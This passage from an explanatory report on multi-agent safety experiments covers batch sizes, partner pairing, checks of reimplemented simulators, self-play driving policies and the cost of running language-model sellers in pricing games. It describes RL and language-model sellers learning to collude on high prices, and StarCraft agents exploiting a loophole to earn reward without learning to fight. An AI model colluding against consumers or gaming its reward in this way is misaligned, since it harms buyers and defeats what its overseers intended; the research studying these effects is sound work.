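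The number of copies can affect results even when an agent has no rival. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained single agents to find their way through a maze, using either 64 or 256 copies of the simulation and the same total number of steps. The agents trained with 256 copies made fewer updates but generally scored higher.

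### How averaging can prevent cooperation

Averaging over more episodes removes lucky accidents, and sellers may need such accidents to discover high prices. In the standard pricing game, suppose a rival switches at random between the competitive price, 1.473, and the monopoly price, 1.925, charging each half the time. The demand formula gives a seller these profits:

| Seller's price | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.925 |
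|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| 1.925 | 0.118 | 0.337 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does. But if a seller tries each price only once, there is a one in four chance that the rival happens to match the seller's price both times. The seller then gets 0.337 from the high price and 0.223 from the low one, which would lead it to raise its price. If the seller instead averages a hundred tries of each price, the chance that the high price looks better is less than one in a million.

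Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed this effect for Q-learning in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. The random part of each update shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the number of interactions in the batch. They studied the stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so agents need a run of chance events to move from one to the other. The rate of such moves falls exponentially as $B$ grows. If one batch size produces one move per thousand updates, doubling it would produce roughly one per million. In simulations that started from defection, agents with smaller batches reached cooperation sooner.

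Large batches make agents more likely to keep the behaviour they started with, so they don't always favour defection. A pair that begins by cooperating would also cooperate for longer. How much of the time agents cooperate in the long run also depends on the payoffs.

With very large batches, agents no longer really learn at the same time. According to *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), Q-learning with infinitely large batches amounts to agents taking turns, each learning while the other's strategy stays fixed. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) suggests that small batches are probably a better model of people in behavioural experiments.

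### PPO sellers that stopped colluding

In Friedrich and colleagues' study, PPO sellers normally raised their prices after competing early in training. In an experiment reported in an appendix, the researchers set the number of parallel copies very high. Prices again fell quickly to the competitive level, but this time they stayed there for the rest of training. In tests after training, the sellers competed throughout the flight, though imperfectly. A laboratory that had chosen this setting only for its speed could have concluded that PPO sellers don't collude in this market.

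Friedrich and colleagues attribute the change to noise. A PPO policy chooses its prices partly at random, so the same two sellers produce a different episode in each copy. This variation probably keeps each seller from learning its rival's underlying policy and adapting to it, so both learn the competitive response instead.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the effect of averaging. The rival follows the same policy in every copy, so more copies should give a more accurate estimate of that policy. Perhaps averaging also removes the chance events that would lead the sellers to raise prices together. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

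The result may also have a simpler explanation. If the total number of episodes stayed the same, the sellers made far fewer updates, and training may have ended before prices had time to rise. Friedrich and colleagues can't rule this out, because they don't state how many copies they used and report no comparison that holds either the data or the number of updates constant.

Their other tests show that the effects of batch settings are hard to predict. Going through each batch more times increased collusion, while splitting each batch into more minibatches reduced it. Smaller minibatches are noisier, which may explain the reduction, although noise helped agents reach cooperation in Geng and colleagues' stag hunt. With DQN, updating less often increased collusion up to a point.

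### One partner or several

When several sellers train in many copies of a market, the program also has to pair them. Arslan and colleagues tested the effect of the pairing in their preregistered experiment. Each run had four sellers in sixteen parallel copies of the standard market. In the fixed arm, sellers A and B met in eight copies and C and D in the other eight for all 8,000 rounds. In the shuffled arm, the program drew new pairs at the end of every episode, after 50 rounds on average.

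The researchers also varied whether sellers could see their rival's prices and whether they could send messages. This gave eight designs across the two arms, and 40 runs across five blocks. Each seller had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table effectively set its price.

Over all of training, the profit index averaged 0.27 higher with a fixed partner than with changing partners (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the difference was positive in all twenty matched pairs of runs. Arslan and colleagues then repeated the comparison in 25 new blocks using plain Q-learning sellers without a language model. The difference averaged 0.31 and was positive in every block.

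Profits rose even when sellers couldn't see their rival's prices. A seller that can't detect a price cut can't punish it, yet the profit index averaged 0.53 with a fixed partner and 0.23 with changing ones. By the end of training, the gap had grown to 0.52. When prices were visible, the final gap was only 0.15, with an interval that included zero, so a fixed partner may mainly have made prices rise sooner. (Arslan and colleagues chose these breakdowns after seeing the data.)

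The hidden-price result isn't collusion in Harrington's sense, because in 80% of tests of fixed-partner sellers, a price cut would have raised profit immediately and drawn no response. The index of 0.53 is also not far above the 0.38 scored by sellers that choose prices at random. Much of the gap between sellers with fixed partners and those with changing partners arose because the sellers with changing partners moved down towards competitive pricing.

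One possible explanation is that two sellers who keep meeting learn from the same sequence of prices. When one tries a high price and earns well, the other earns well at the same moment, and both raise their estimates of the prices they chose. Changing partners would break this link. Alternatively, a seller with several partners may learn the best response to their average behaviour. The follow-up experiments partly fit both explanations. In one experiment with only two sellers, shuffling always brought back the same partner, and the effect disappeared.

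A programming mistake in another follow-up provided further evidence. The researchers meant to give each seller one permanent partner, but the program drew the pairs separately in each copy, so each seller had about three permanent partners at once. Profits were only 0.05 higher than with full shuffling, compared with 0.23 after the researchers corrected the program. With five blocks, the estimate of 0.05 is imprecise (interval −0.07 to 0.17), but a mistake like this could easily hide the effect an experiment is meant to detect.

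### Fewer updates in the shuffled arm

The two arms of the main experiment also differed in how often training updated the language model. Training used policy gradient, the family of methods, including PPO, that adjust a policy directly. Each seller in both arms made 64,000 pricing decisions. Fixed-partner sellers received 927 to 933 updates, or one for about every 70 decisions. Sellers in the shuffled arm, where all the copies ended their episodes together, received 5.9 times fewer, at 152 to 164, or one for about every 400 decisions.

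The main experiment alone therefore can't show whether prices depended on the partners or on the updates. Two checks point to the partners. The plain Q-learning sellers showed the effect too, although they made no policy-gradient updates. The researchers also switched off the language model's influence on prices in both arms for sellers that could see their rival's prices but not send messages. The difference between the arms hardly changed (0.204 compared with 0.206).

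Arslan and colleagues added the Q-learning table because policy gradient alone didn't lead to collusion. In three blocks, sellers whose language model set the price had average profit indices of 0.18 with a fixed partner and 0.11 with changing ones, and none of 48 tests found collusion. The researchers also tried policy gradient in a simplified version without the language model. None of 265 tests at the end of training found collusion, although Q-learning reached it with the same table. This failure is specific to these settings, since Friedrich and colleagues' PPO sellers did raise their prices.

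In a smaller, exploratory extension, Arslan and colleagues had language models set prices from written instructions, without training. When the prompt left out the rival's price, two Qwen models earned more with a fixed partner than with one that changed every round, by 0.38 and 0.55 of the gap between competitive and monopoly earnings. Models from two other families showed no effect with the price left out. The Qwen models could still have worked out the rival's price from their own sales, so the result doesn't rule out punishment. When the prompt included the rival's price, the smaller Qwen model showed an effect in the first ten blocks but not in ten more.

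### What a million copies improve

In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) studied why agents trained with PPO often stop improving well below the best possible score. They found that the policy could keep changing a great deal without getting better, because each update was too large for the amount of data behind it. Adding parallel copies of the environment helps by making each update less noisy and by making the policy change less for a given amount of experience.

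Their largest experiment used Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics world with randomly generated tasks. With the usual 2,048 parallel copies of the world, agents stopped improving before ten billion steps, and their performance later declined. With 1,048,576 copies on 128 GPUs, they were still improving at a trillion steps. Each update with the larger number of copies used about 268 million steps, so a trillion steps allowed only about 3,700 updates.

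Two experiments with the same number of copies can also give different results if they divide the extra data differently. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the minibatch size and learning rate fixed and using more minibatches. On a set of robot-control tasks, they reran an existing experiment with 24,576 copies and changed only the minibatch size, from 98,304 to 16,384. PPO did much better with the smaller minibatches.

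These tests involved single agents, for which a higher score is an improvement. In a multi-agent safety experiment, the researcher also wants to study the learning process. A seller that learns from live sales in one market gets noisy data and may change its prices erratically. Training its simulated counterpart on a million copies of the market could remove that erratic pricing, which would matter in the real market.

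But a single copy isn't always the most realistic choice. A retailer that pools sales data from 500 towns resembles a learner with 500 copies, and it may face a different rival in each town. Gigaflow's driving policy trained in 38,400 parallel worlds and learned from very large batches. If its developers release it with learning switched off, retraining it with one copy would match the system people use less closely.

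As Beukman and colleagues point out, a single copy can imitate many by collecting episodes one after another and waiting to update. Parallel copies cannot imitate a single copy that updates after every episode, because the single copy plays its second episode with a policy already changed by the first, while parallel copies all play with the same policy.

### Checks for an experimenter

If each of $N$ copies runs for $K$ steps between updates, a run with $U$ updates uses a total amount of data

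$$D = N \times K \times U$$

Increasing $N$ while keeping $K$ fixed must change either $U$ or $D$, so an experimenter needs two comparisons, one with $D$ fixed and fewer updates, and one with $U$ fixed and more data. If collusion disappears in the fixed-data comparison but not in the fixed-update one, the sellers probably had too few updates. If it disappears in both, the larger batches are probably responsible. For PPO, the experimenter should also repeat both comparisons with a fixed minibatch size and with a fixed number of minibatches.

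The exploration schedule may also need to change. Friedrich and colleagues reduced their sellers' randomness according to how many episodes had passed. A seller that makes only 10 updates would have to learn from just a few batches at each level of randomness.

In the airline example, a researcher could compare 1, 10 and 100 copies in both ways, with 100 training runs at each setting. This takes about 226 million simulated periods, or less than four minutes at a million periods per second, not counting the time spent on learning.

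The program should also record which partner each agent meets in each copy, and the researcher should use these records to check that the pairing code worked. Arslan and colleagues did this for sixteen of their shuffled runs and found that each possible partner accounted for 29% to 36% of a seller's meetings, close to the intended third. They also counted the updates in each arm, which can reveal an accidental difference in training.

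Finally, the researcher should repeat some of the runs with the number of copies, update schedule and partners the real system would have. If that system learns from a single market, each run should use one copy of the market. Each run still has to make its updates in sequence, but the chip can train many runs at once if the networks are small. With large networks, even the 59 runs needed for a good chance of catching a behaviour that appears in one run in twenty may be too expensive.

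## What a simplified environment can and cannot show

A researcher can match the number of copies, the update schedule and the partners to a real system and still misrepresent the environment it operates in. Most fast environments are rewrites of slower programs, which were simplified models of something else. A rewrite may implement the original's rules incorrectly. The original may lack the problem that researchers want to study, such as a conflict of interest or hidden information. And a result that holds in the simulation may not hold in a real market or on a real road. Extra training runs don't fix these flaws, because every run shares them.

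### Checking a rewrite against the original

To check JaxMARL's simple particle tasks, Rutherford and colleagues played 1,000 episodes of random actions and found that every observation and reward matched the original to within 0.0001. By the rule of three, the two versions therefore disagree in at most about 0.3% of random episodes. This bound doesn't cover trained agents, which reach situations that random ones rarely do.

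The check on Hanabi, the cooperative card game, is stronger. Rutherford and colleagues took 10,000 games that trained models had played in the original program, replayed the same moves in their version, and got the same states and scores. Random players usually lose at Hanabi quickly, so random games would have left the later stages almost untested. For Overcooked, they trained a policy in their version and scored it in both versions during training. The scores were similar, but each comparison used ten episodes, and they show results for only one of the five kitchen layouts.

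Karten and colleagues combine several such checks in their automatic rewriting. Their coding agent tests each component alone, then components together, then compares whole episodes with the same seeds and actions. Finally, policies trained in each version play in the other. The component tests help because a mismatch in a whole episode can have many causes. On HalfCheetah, the running robot, an agent that could only compare whole episodes had not produced a correct version after 42 attempts. With component tests, it caught errors such as a force with the wrong sign and finished in five attempts.

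Karten and colleagues report that all five of their environments passed the exchange of policies, but their HalfCheetah figures don't support this. Policies trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in the original. The difference of 107 exceeds the 100-point margin they set for calling the two versions equivalent.

In their Pokémon experiment, each policy won equally often in both versions, but policies trained in the fast version beat a scripted opponent in 40.6% of games, compared with 31.3% for policies trained in the original. If the rules are identical, something else about training must have differed, such as the amount of experience. Testing finished policies in both versions shows that the versions score the same behaviour in the same way. A study of how often a behaviour emerges also needs training in both versions to produce the same range of behaviours.

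Even a rare discrepancy can matter, because training reinforces any behaviour that exploits it to earn reward. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Jakob Foerster describes how agents in the StarCraft benchmark learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought competently, so the agents earned high rewards without learning to fight. The benchmark's developers later closed this loophole. A rewrite that doesn't use the StarCraft engine can't have the same loophole, but it may have others that random play would never find. Karten and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the exchange of policies as stronger ones become available.

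Some developers require only that agents learn similarly in the reimplementation and the original. *JAXtari* (2026), which reimplements Atari video games, compares learning curves in 15 games and uses language-model agents and human experts to audit the code. Final scores in the two versions are of the same order of magnitude, but how often a behaviour appears could still differ greatly. Agents also discovered the same shortcuts in both versions, which is better evidence for a safety researcher than similar scores.

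### StarCraft without StarCraft

JaxMARL simplifies some of the environments it reproduces. SMAX, its substitute for the StarCraft benchmark SMAC, represents each unit as a disc on a flat surface. Rutherford and colleagues left out three unit types with special abilities. They also removed one race's slow healing and another's rechargeable shields, and gave extra health to the units that lost their shields.

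Changes to the enemy and the reward probably matter more. SMAC's scripted enemy walks to a fixed point and attacks whatever it meets on the way, so it often fails to chase fleeing units. SMAX's enemy searches for its opponents. In SMAC's battle of 27 units against 30, a team that acts at random earns about 10 of the 20 available points, because almost all the reward is for doing damage. SMAX always gives half the reward for damage and half for winning.

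SMAX is related to SMAC, but its scenarios differ in difficulty. Ten marines against eleven is significantly harder in SMAX, while three stalkers against five zealots is much easier. JaxMARL's robot tasks, called MABrax, run on a different physics engine from the MuJoCo tasks they imitate. Agents learn in a broadly similar way in both, but Rutherford and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly.

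Experiments in a simplified environment can support firm conclusions about that environment. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 SMAX runs produce a team that sacrifices the same member in every battle. This would establish that PPO can produce such teams when agents share a reward and see only part of the battlefield. Another thousand runs with a different reward could test whether the reward causes this behaviour. But the experiment wouldn't show that 5% of teams trained in StarCraft would do the same. Estimating that share would take many runs in the original game. If 1 of 20 runs showed the behaviour, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 24%.

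### Whether the game contains the problem

Researchers use SMAC to study coordination among agents with limited sight. But on many of its maps, a team can win a fair share of battles with a policy that depends only on the time step and which unit is acting, not on what the agents see. Even a perfect copy of such a map would provide little evidence about coordination under limited sight.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked for this weakness in 37 popular scenarios. They compared the scores of agents trained with and without memory, using ten seeds for each. If important information is hidden, an agent that remembers earlier observations should do better. Memory gave a significant advantage in only 16 scenarios, including all 12 SMAX maps and all three particle tasks, and it gave no significant advantage in any of the 16 Overcooked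 layouts.

It also made no significant difference in Hanabi. Players in Hanabi can't see their own cards, so the game clearly hides important information, and the result probably reflects the algorithms' failure to use their memory. The test measures what particular trained agents do, so a better algorithm could produce a different result in the same game.

Tessera and colleagues also measured whether one agent's private information helps to predict another agent's action:

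$$I\left(\tau^i, O^i;\ A^j \mid \tau^j, O^j\right)$$

Here $O^i$ is what agent $i$ sees now, $\tau^i$ is its history of observations and actions, and $A^j$ is agent $j$'s action. The quantity is zero if agent $i$'s information adds nothing to what agent $j$'s own observation and history already reveal. In the original Overcooked, where both cooks see the whole kitchen, only one of five layouts passed this test. In a newer version designed to hide information, nine of eleven passed. A study of whether agents share or conceal what they know would have much more to observe in the newer version.

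The test is easy to pass. The measured value only has to exceed the average obtained after shuffling the actions, which pure noise would do about half the time, and a scenario passes if any agent meets that threshold under any of the training methods. The difference between the two versions is therefore more convincing than either count.

A game's payoffs also need checking. Guo and colleagues plotted them in Schelling diagrams to verify that each SocialJax game is a social dilemma. In an orchard game, an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated, so the motive to defect is more likely fear than greed. In Coop Mining, the motive was mainly greed. A remedy for greed that works in Coop Mining could therefore fail in the orchard game, even though both are social dilemmas.

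### A stag hunt with a wandering stag

Adding detail to a game can change its outcome even when the payoffs stay the same. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, studied a stag hunt with these rewards, A's first:

| | B hunts | B forages |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts | 25, 25 | −1, 2 |
| A forages | 2, −1 | 2, 2 |

Two hunters catch the stag, but a lone hunter gets mauled. As in any stag hunt, mutual hunting and mutual foraging are both stable. If B hunts with probability $q$, hunting is better for A when

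$$25q - (1-q) > 2 \;\Rightarrow\; q > \tfrac{3}{26} \approx 12\%$$

On paper, then, A should hunt unless it is almost certain that B will forage.

The researchers modelled this choice on a five-by-five grid, where two agents could walk to a stag or to one of two plants. They varied whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random positions, and whether the stag walked towards the nearest agent or moved at random. In each of the eight versions, they trained five pairs of independent learners with PPO for 4 million steps.

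| Agents' start | Stag's start | Stag approaches the nearest agent | Stag moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Hunting and foraging | Almost only foraging |
| Random | Fixed | Hunting and foraging | Almost only foraging |
| Fixed | Random | Hunting and foraging | Hunting and foraging |
| Random | Random | Hunting and foraging | Almost only foraging |

Better outcomes were possible in the three versions where agents almost only foraged. For the first half of training, Yasir and colleagues removed the reward for foraging and added a small penalty for each step, then restored the original rules. Agents trained this way kept hunting, and pairs of them averaged between 8 and 15 points each, compared with about 2 for pairs of foragers. Without this temporary change, neither longer training nor different hyperparameters brought any improvement.

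The stag's movement explains the foraging better than greater complexity, which is the explanation Yasir and colleagues give. The number of random elements doesn't explain the pattern, because agents hunted in one version where both the stag's starting position and its movement were random, but foraged in a version where only its movement was random. A stag that approaches the agents makes an accidental joint catch more likely, and agents learn from early catches that hunting is rewarded.

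They also describe foraging as the risk-dominant outcome, which normally means the better choice against a partner equally likely to hunt or forage. Against such a partner, hunting earns 12 points on average and foraging earns 2, so hunting is risk-dominant by this definition. The payoffs therefore give no reason to expect foraging. The agents apparently foraged because they rarely caught the stag together while learning.

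With five runs per version, even the individual cells of the table are uncertain. If all five pairs forage, the true share of pairs that learn to hunt could still be as high as 43%. A thousand runs of each of the eight versions would take 32 billion steps. At the 40 million steps per second that JaxMARL reached on the similarly small Coin Game, the simulation would take about 13 minutes, not counting the time for learning. Those runs would show whether the exception in the third row is real, but not which kind of stag better represents a real opportunity to cooperate, since that depends on the situation the game stands for.

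### Self-play drivers in human traffic

Driving offers a better test of whether results carry over, because researchers have recordings of human driving. In self-play, copies of a policy can settle on habits that work only with one another. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes cars that speed up unnaturally to reach their goals and turn too sharply to avoid collisions. Part of the cause is that researchers commonly reward a car only when it reaches its goal and then remove it from the road.

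Gigaflow's developers addressed this kind of problem with nine individually tuned reward terms. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried a small sample of human driving instead. They first trained a policy $\tau$ to imitate as little as 10 minutes of recorded driving and froze it. They then trained the self-play policy $\pi$ to minimise

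$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big) \right]$$

The first term is PPO's usual objective with the sign reversed. Its reward is +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises differences from the imitation policy in the situations $o$ that the new policy encounters. For example, if the imitation policy would brake with probability 0.9, the difference $D_{\text{KL}}$ is 0.37 when the new policy brakes with probability 0.5, and 3.8 when it brakes with probability 0.01. The penalty therefore mainly discourages behaviour that a human driver would find very strange.

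Training took 20 billion steps and 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new nine-second scenes, in which every other road user followed its recorded path. The last column of the table shows a model trained mainly to imitate people, using 52 days of driving data.

| Result | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human data | With 3 hours | Imitation, 52 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
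| Collisions the policy caused | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| All collisions in recorded traffic | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Left the road in recorded traffic | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Collisions among copies of itself | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the share of scenes in which the car reached its goal without crashing or leaving the road rose only from 96.7% to 96.8%. The new policy left the road more often, and collisions that were not its fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. Those collisions may have increased because the new policy drives more slowly, taking 64 steps to finish a scene instead of 38, and recorded cars can't brake for a slower car in front.

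The crashes did become much less dangerous with human data. Cornelisse and colleagues measured the change in speed in each collision the policies caused. Self-play alone produced about 50 collisions with a change above 15 mph, the point at which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, while a policy trained with human data produced about one.

These results show that the new policy conflicts less often with what people did in the recordings, but not how people would respond to it, because recorded drivers can't react to it. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore treat performance on real roads as an open question.

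Measuring human likeness directly is difficult too. Chang and colleagues raised the realism score of self-play cars from 0.710 to 0.741 by anchoring them to a larger imitation model. But the score measures closeness to the recording. In one scene, the simulated car lost points for legally driving straight on where the recorded car had turned into a car park. Where faulty sensor data made recorded cars appear to collide, agents that reproduced the collision scored higher.

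Chang and colleagues also used their simulated drivers as traffic for testing other driving software. They compared the software's scores in this traffic with its scores against recorded traffic. The two were less correlated than when a leading imitation model supplied the simulated traffic. The researchers take this as a sign that their drivers react more realistically. But unrealistic traffic could also lower the correlation, so the result supports their view only together with their examples of cars reacting sensibly.

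### Paying for realism with speed

The driving policies above receive exact positions and speeds instead of images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that gives each car a camera view. It draws vehicles as plain boxes, lanes as strips and traffic lights as small spheres. One GPU can simulate about 50,000 agent steps per second, roughly a sixth of PufferDrive's training speed without images, although the two figures come from different tests. At the same image size, Gigapixel renders about 1,000 times as fast as the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM.

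Even at this speed, learning from images by trial and error took too much experience, so Rowe and colleagues first trained a small teacher policy on exact positions for 25 billion steps. A larger student policy then drove from camera views for 150 million steps, learning to copy what the teacher would have done at each step. In a test with a smaller network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than direct reinforcement learning to reach the same score.

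The student could learn to drive from box drawings, but it needed real images to apply that skill to photographs. The researchers paired real images with box drawings of the same scenes and retrained only the part of the network that processes images, so that both versions of a scene produced similar internal signals. In HUGSIM, which reconstructs real streets, one version of the student scored 33.2 out of 100, compared with 20.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. Without the matching step, the student scored 18.5.

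A larger network had a smaller advantage over the imitation policy, 38.5 against 35.7, and did worse on the most hostile scenes, 21.6 against 32.5. The self-play policy tended to yield to aggressive cars and get stuck, while the imitation policy drove fast enough to escape them. When the self-play policy did collide, its average speed was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitation policy.

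The right amount of detail depends partly on the size of the network. Rowe and colleagues found that a faster drawing method sped up overall training less as the network grew, as Amdahl's law would predict. Adding realism therefore slows training proportionally less for a researcher with a large network than for one with a small table. But Gigapixel's box drawings don't contain road debris, heavy rain or glare, so researchers can't use it to measure how often a policy fails because of them.

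The choice also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of runs in a simulator, and this differs from the share in the real system by $b$. With $n$ runs, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

With $p$ near 5%, a thousand runs in a simple simulator have a sampling error of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 4.9 points for twenty runs in a detailed one. If the detailed simulator is accurate, the simple one gives the better estimate only when $b$ is below about 4.8 points. Researchers don't know $b$ in advance, and they can't estimate it from more runs of the simple simulator alone. They need at least some runs in the detailed one or data from the real system.

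### Which conclusions carry over

Simple environments are most convincing for claims that don't involve a rate. One verified example proves that something can happen. Pairs of pricing agents, each just a small table, settled on high prices without ever exchanging a message, which refutes the claim that high prices require an agreement. A simple environment can also isolate a cause, because the researcher can change how the stag moves in a stag hunt game, or how often sellers switch partners, and keep everything else fixed. The researcher can also calculate some answers exactly, such as the most profitable way for a pricing agent to cheat.

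The main objection to simplified environments is that a rate measured in one may depend on details its designer chose for convenience. In the pricing game, offering sellers 200 prices instead of 15 lowered the average index from 0.64 to 0.23. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) reports that agents trained in one network-security simulator won 99.1% of the time there and 47.4% in another. With a second training method, the gap was 70% smaller, but only because the agents won less often in the first simulator. Their win rate in the other was also slightly lower, at 45.2%. A small gap between simulators therefore does not show that a policy works well in either.

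The ranking of methods seems to carry over to new settings better than rates do. When Cornelisse and colleagues tested their human-anchored policies on 200 especially difficult scenes, the rate of collisions the policies caused rose from about 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%, but they still did better than both self-play alone and imitation. In Rowe and colleagues' work, three training methods ranked in the same order in HUGSIM as in the box world. But the reversal in HUGSIM's most hostile scenes shows that rankings can change too. Both studies moved policies from one simulator or set of recordings to another, and neither comparison included driving on a public road.

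Fast simulation can help here if researchers use the runs to test different environments instead of more seeds. If an effect persists when they change the map, the payoffs and the agents' information, it is less likely to come from one arbitrary design choice. All the variations still lack whatever their designers left out, so each kind of claim needs its own further test.

| Claim | What a simple environment can establish | Further test needed |
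|---|---|---|
| A behaviour can emerge | One verified case, under these rules and this learning method | Reproduce it with the real system's learning method, information and partners |
| A behaviour never emerges | One counterexample refutes the claim if the claim covers this environment | A counterexample in a realistic setting, if the claim concerns only real systems |
| A particular feature causes it | Changing only that feature changes the outcome here | Make the same change in other environments, including a detailed one |
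| One method is safer than another | Their order under these rules | Compare them in a detailed simulator and in the hardest cases |
| A behaviour emerges in 5% of runs | The share for this environment and these settings, with a margin of error | Measure the share in the real system, or estimate the bias from runs in both versions |
| A trained policy is safe | An upper limit on the rate of failures that the simulator can produce | Test situations the simulator leaves out, then monitor limited real use |

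## When the agents are language models

A fast simulator saves almost no time when the agents are language models, because generating text takes far longer than simulating the world. In the standard pricing game, the environment only has to evaluate a demand formula, so at 100,000 steps per second it simulates a thousand rounds in a hundredth of a second. By Amdahl's law, that is the most time a faster simulator could save. If each seller is a language model that writes 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text, usually a word or part of one) before naming a price, generating the text for those rounds at 100 tokens per second takes more than five hours, even if both sellers write at once.

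### What a thousand runs would cost

A run here means one complete game between language models, with no training. If two agents play 1,000 rounds and each uses 2,000 tokens per turn, one run uses 4 million tokens and 1,024 runs use about 4.1 billion.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives the prices of a recent open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. DeepSeek's own service charges $0.60 per million tokens written and $0.15 per million tokens of new input, and doubles both at peak hours. Writing 4.1 billion tokens off-peak would cost about $2,460. If each prompt includes 3,000 tokens of instructions and price history, reading them adds about $920, for a total of roughly $3,400, or $3.30 per run.

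By comparison, training the 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* would cost about 30 cents on one processor core, at five cents per core-hour. The language-model version costs over 10,000 times as much, even though its sellers play only 1,000 rounds each, compared with 2 million for the Q-learners.

Many laboratories can afford $3,400, and prices are falling. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in 2026, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. But $3,400 pays for only one setting. A 225-point grid with a thousand runs at each point would cost about $760,000.

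More hardware can run more games at once, but it does little to shorten a single game, because each round depends on the one before.

### Ten runs per condition

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) put language models into the standard pricing game in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their main model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which they ran on their own hardware. In each round, the prompt gave a seller its production cost, its previous plan and up to 100 rounds of prices, sales and profits, but not the demand formula. The seller replied with a price, a reason and a new plan. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

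A full run took 48 to 72 hours, which the researchers give as their reason for using only ten runs per condition. Their 100 runs took a total of 2,235 hours. Much of that time went to running the language models. A round took about 173 seconds with two language models, but only 94 when a Q-learning table replaced one of them.

Keppo and colleagues studied whether collusion survives when sellers differ. They report each price as a percentage above 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. That is the wrong reference for larger markets, because the demand formula gives lower competitive prices for three, four and five sellers (1.37, 1.33 and 1.31). The price index below uses the correct benchmarks for each market.

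| Sellers | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Two short-sighted models | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| A 32-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| A model and a frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| A model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 0.24 |
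| Three patient models | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Four patient models | 1.63 | 0.42 |
| Five patient models | 1.51 | 0.26 |

(Prices never settled with five sellers or with a Q-learner, so those rows give the lowest price in the last round.)

The prompt made a seller patient or short-sighted by stating how much later profits should count. Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one cut the index by more than half, as did hiding one seller's prices from the other. In one run, the seller without price data kept its price at about 1.60, and its rival learned to charge 1.55. Pairing models of different sizes had little effect on the index, though agreement took 458 rounds on average instead of 195. The larger model kept its price high while the smaller one experimented, and the smaller one eventually followed.

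The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.03 in the conditions where prices settled, so ten runs are plenty to establish that these differences lower the average price. Ten runs give much less information about how often exceptions occur. All ten patient pairs settled on high prices, but that result is compatible with up to 28% of such pairs not doing so.

The corrected benchmarks change the result for larger markets. Keppo and colleagues reported that five sellers charged only 3% more than the competitive price, but the corrected figure is about 15%. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a three-seller market, 2.00, though the models may have settled on it because it is a round number.

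The Q-learner result is the weakest. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a mixture of algorithms disrupts collusion, and suggest that regulators could encourage such mixtures. But the re-matching experiments suggest that a frozen Q-learner may do badly with any new partner, whatever algorithm the partner uses. The exploration schedule also gave each Q-learner only about 250 random price choices during training, far too few to try every entry in a table of the usual size. Pairing two Q-learners from separate runs as a control would help separate these explanations, with almost no extra work.

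### Prices that no profit-maximiser would choose

As a check, Keppo and colleagues repeated some conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, above the monopoly price of 1.925. Under the demand formula, each would earn 0.239 per round at that price, compared with 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. Two short-sighted sellers charged about 1.05, barely above cost.

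Neither price is a sensible response to this market's profits, but both could come from the model's training data. Textbooks cover how sellers of identical goods compete the price down to cost, and how patient sellers can keep it high. This explanation is speculative, but unlike a Q-learner, a language model does start with information about markets.

Instructions can also change prices a lot, but an instruction that works on one model can evidently fail on another. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, prices in patient pairs fell from 2.31 to 1.04. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents based on DeepSeek-R1 kept colluding after similar instructions.

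### Twenty thousand agents

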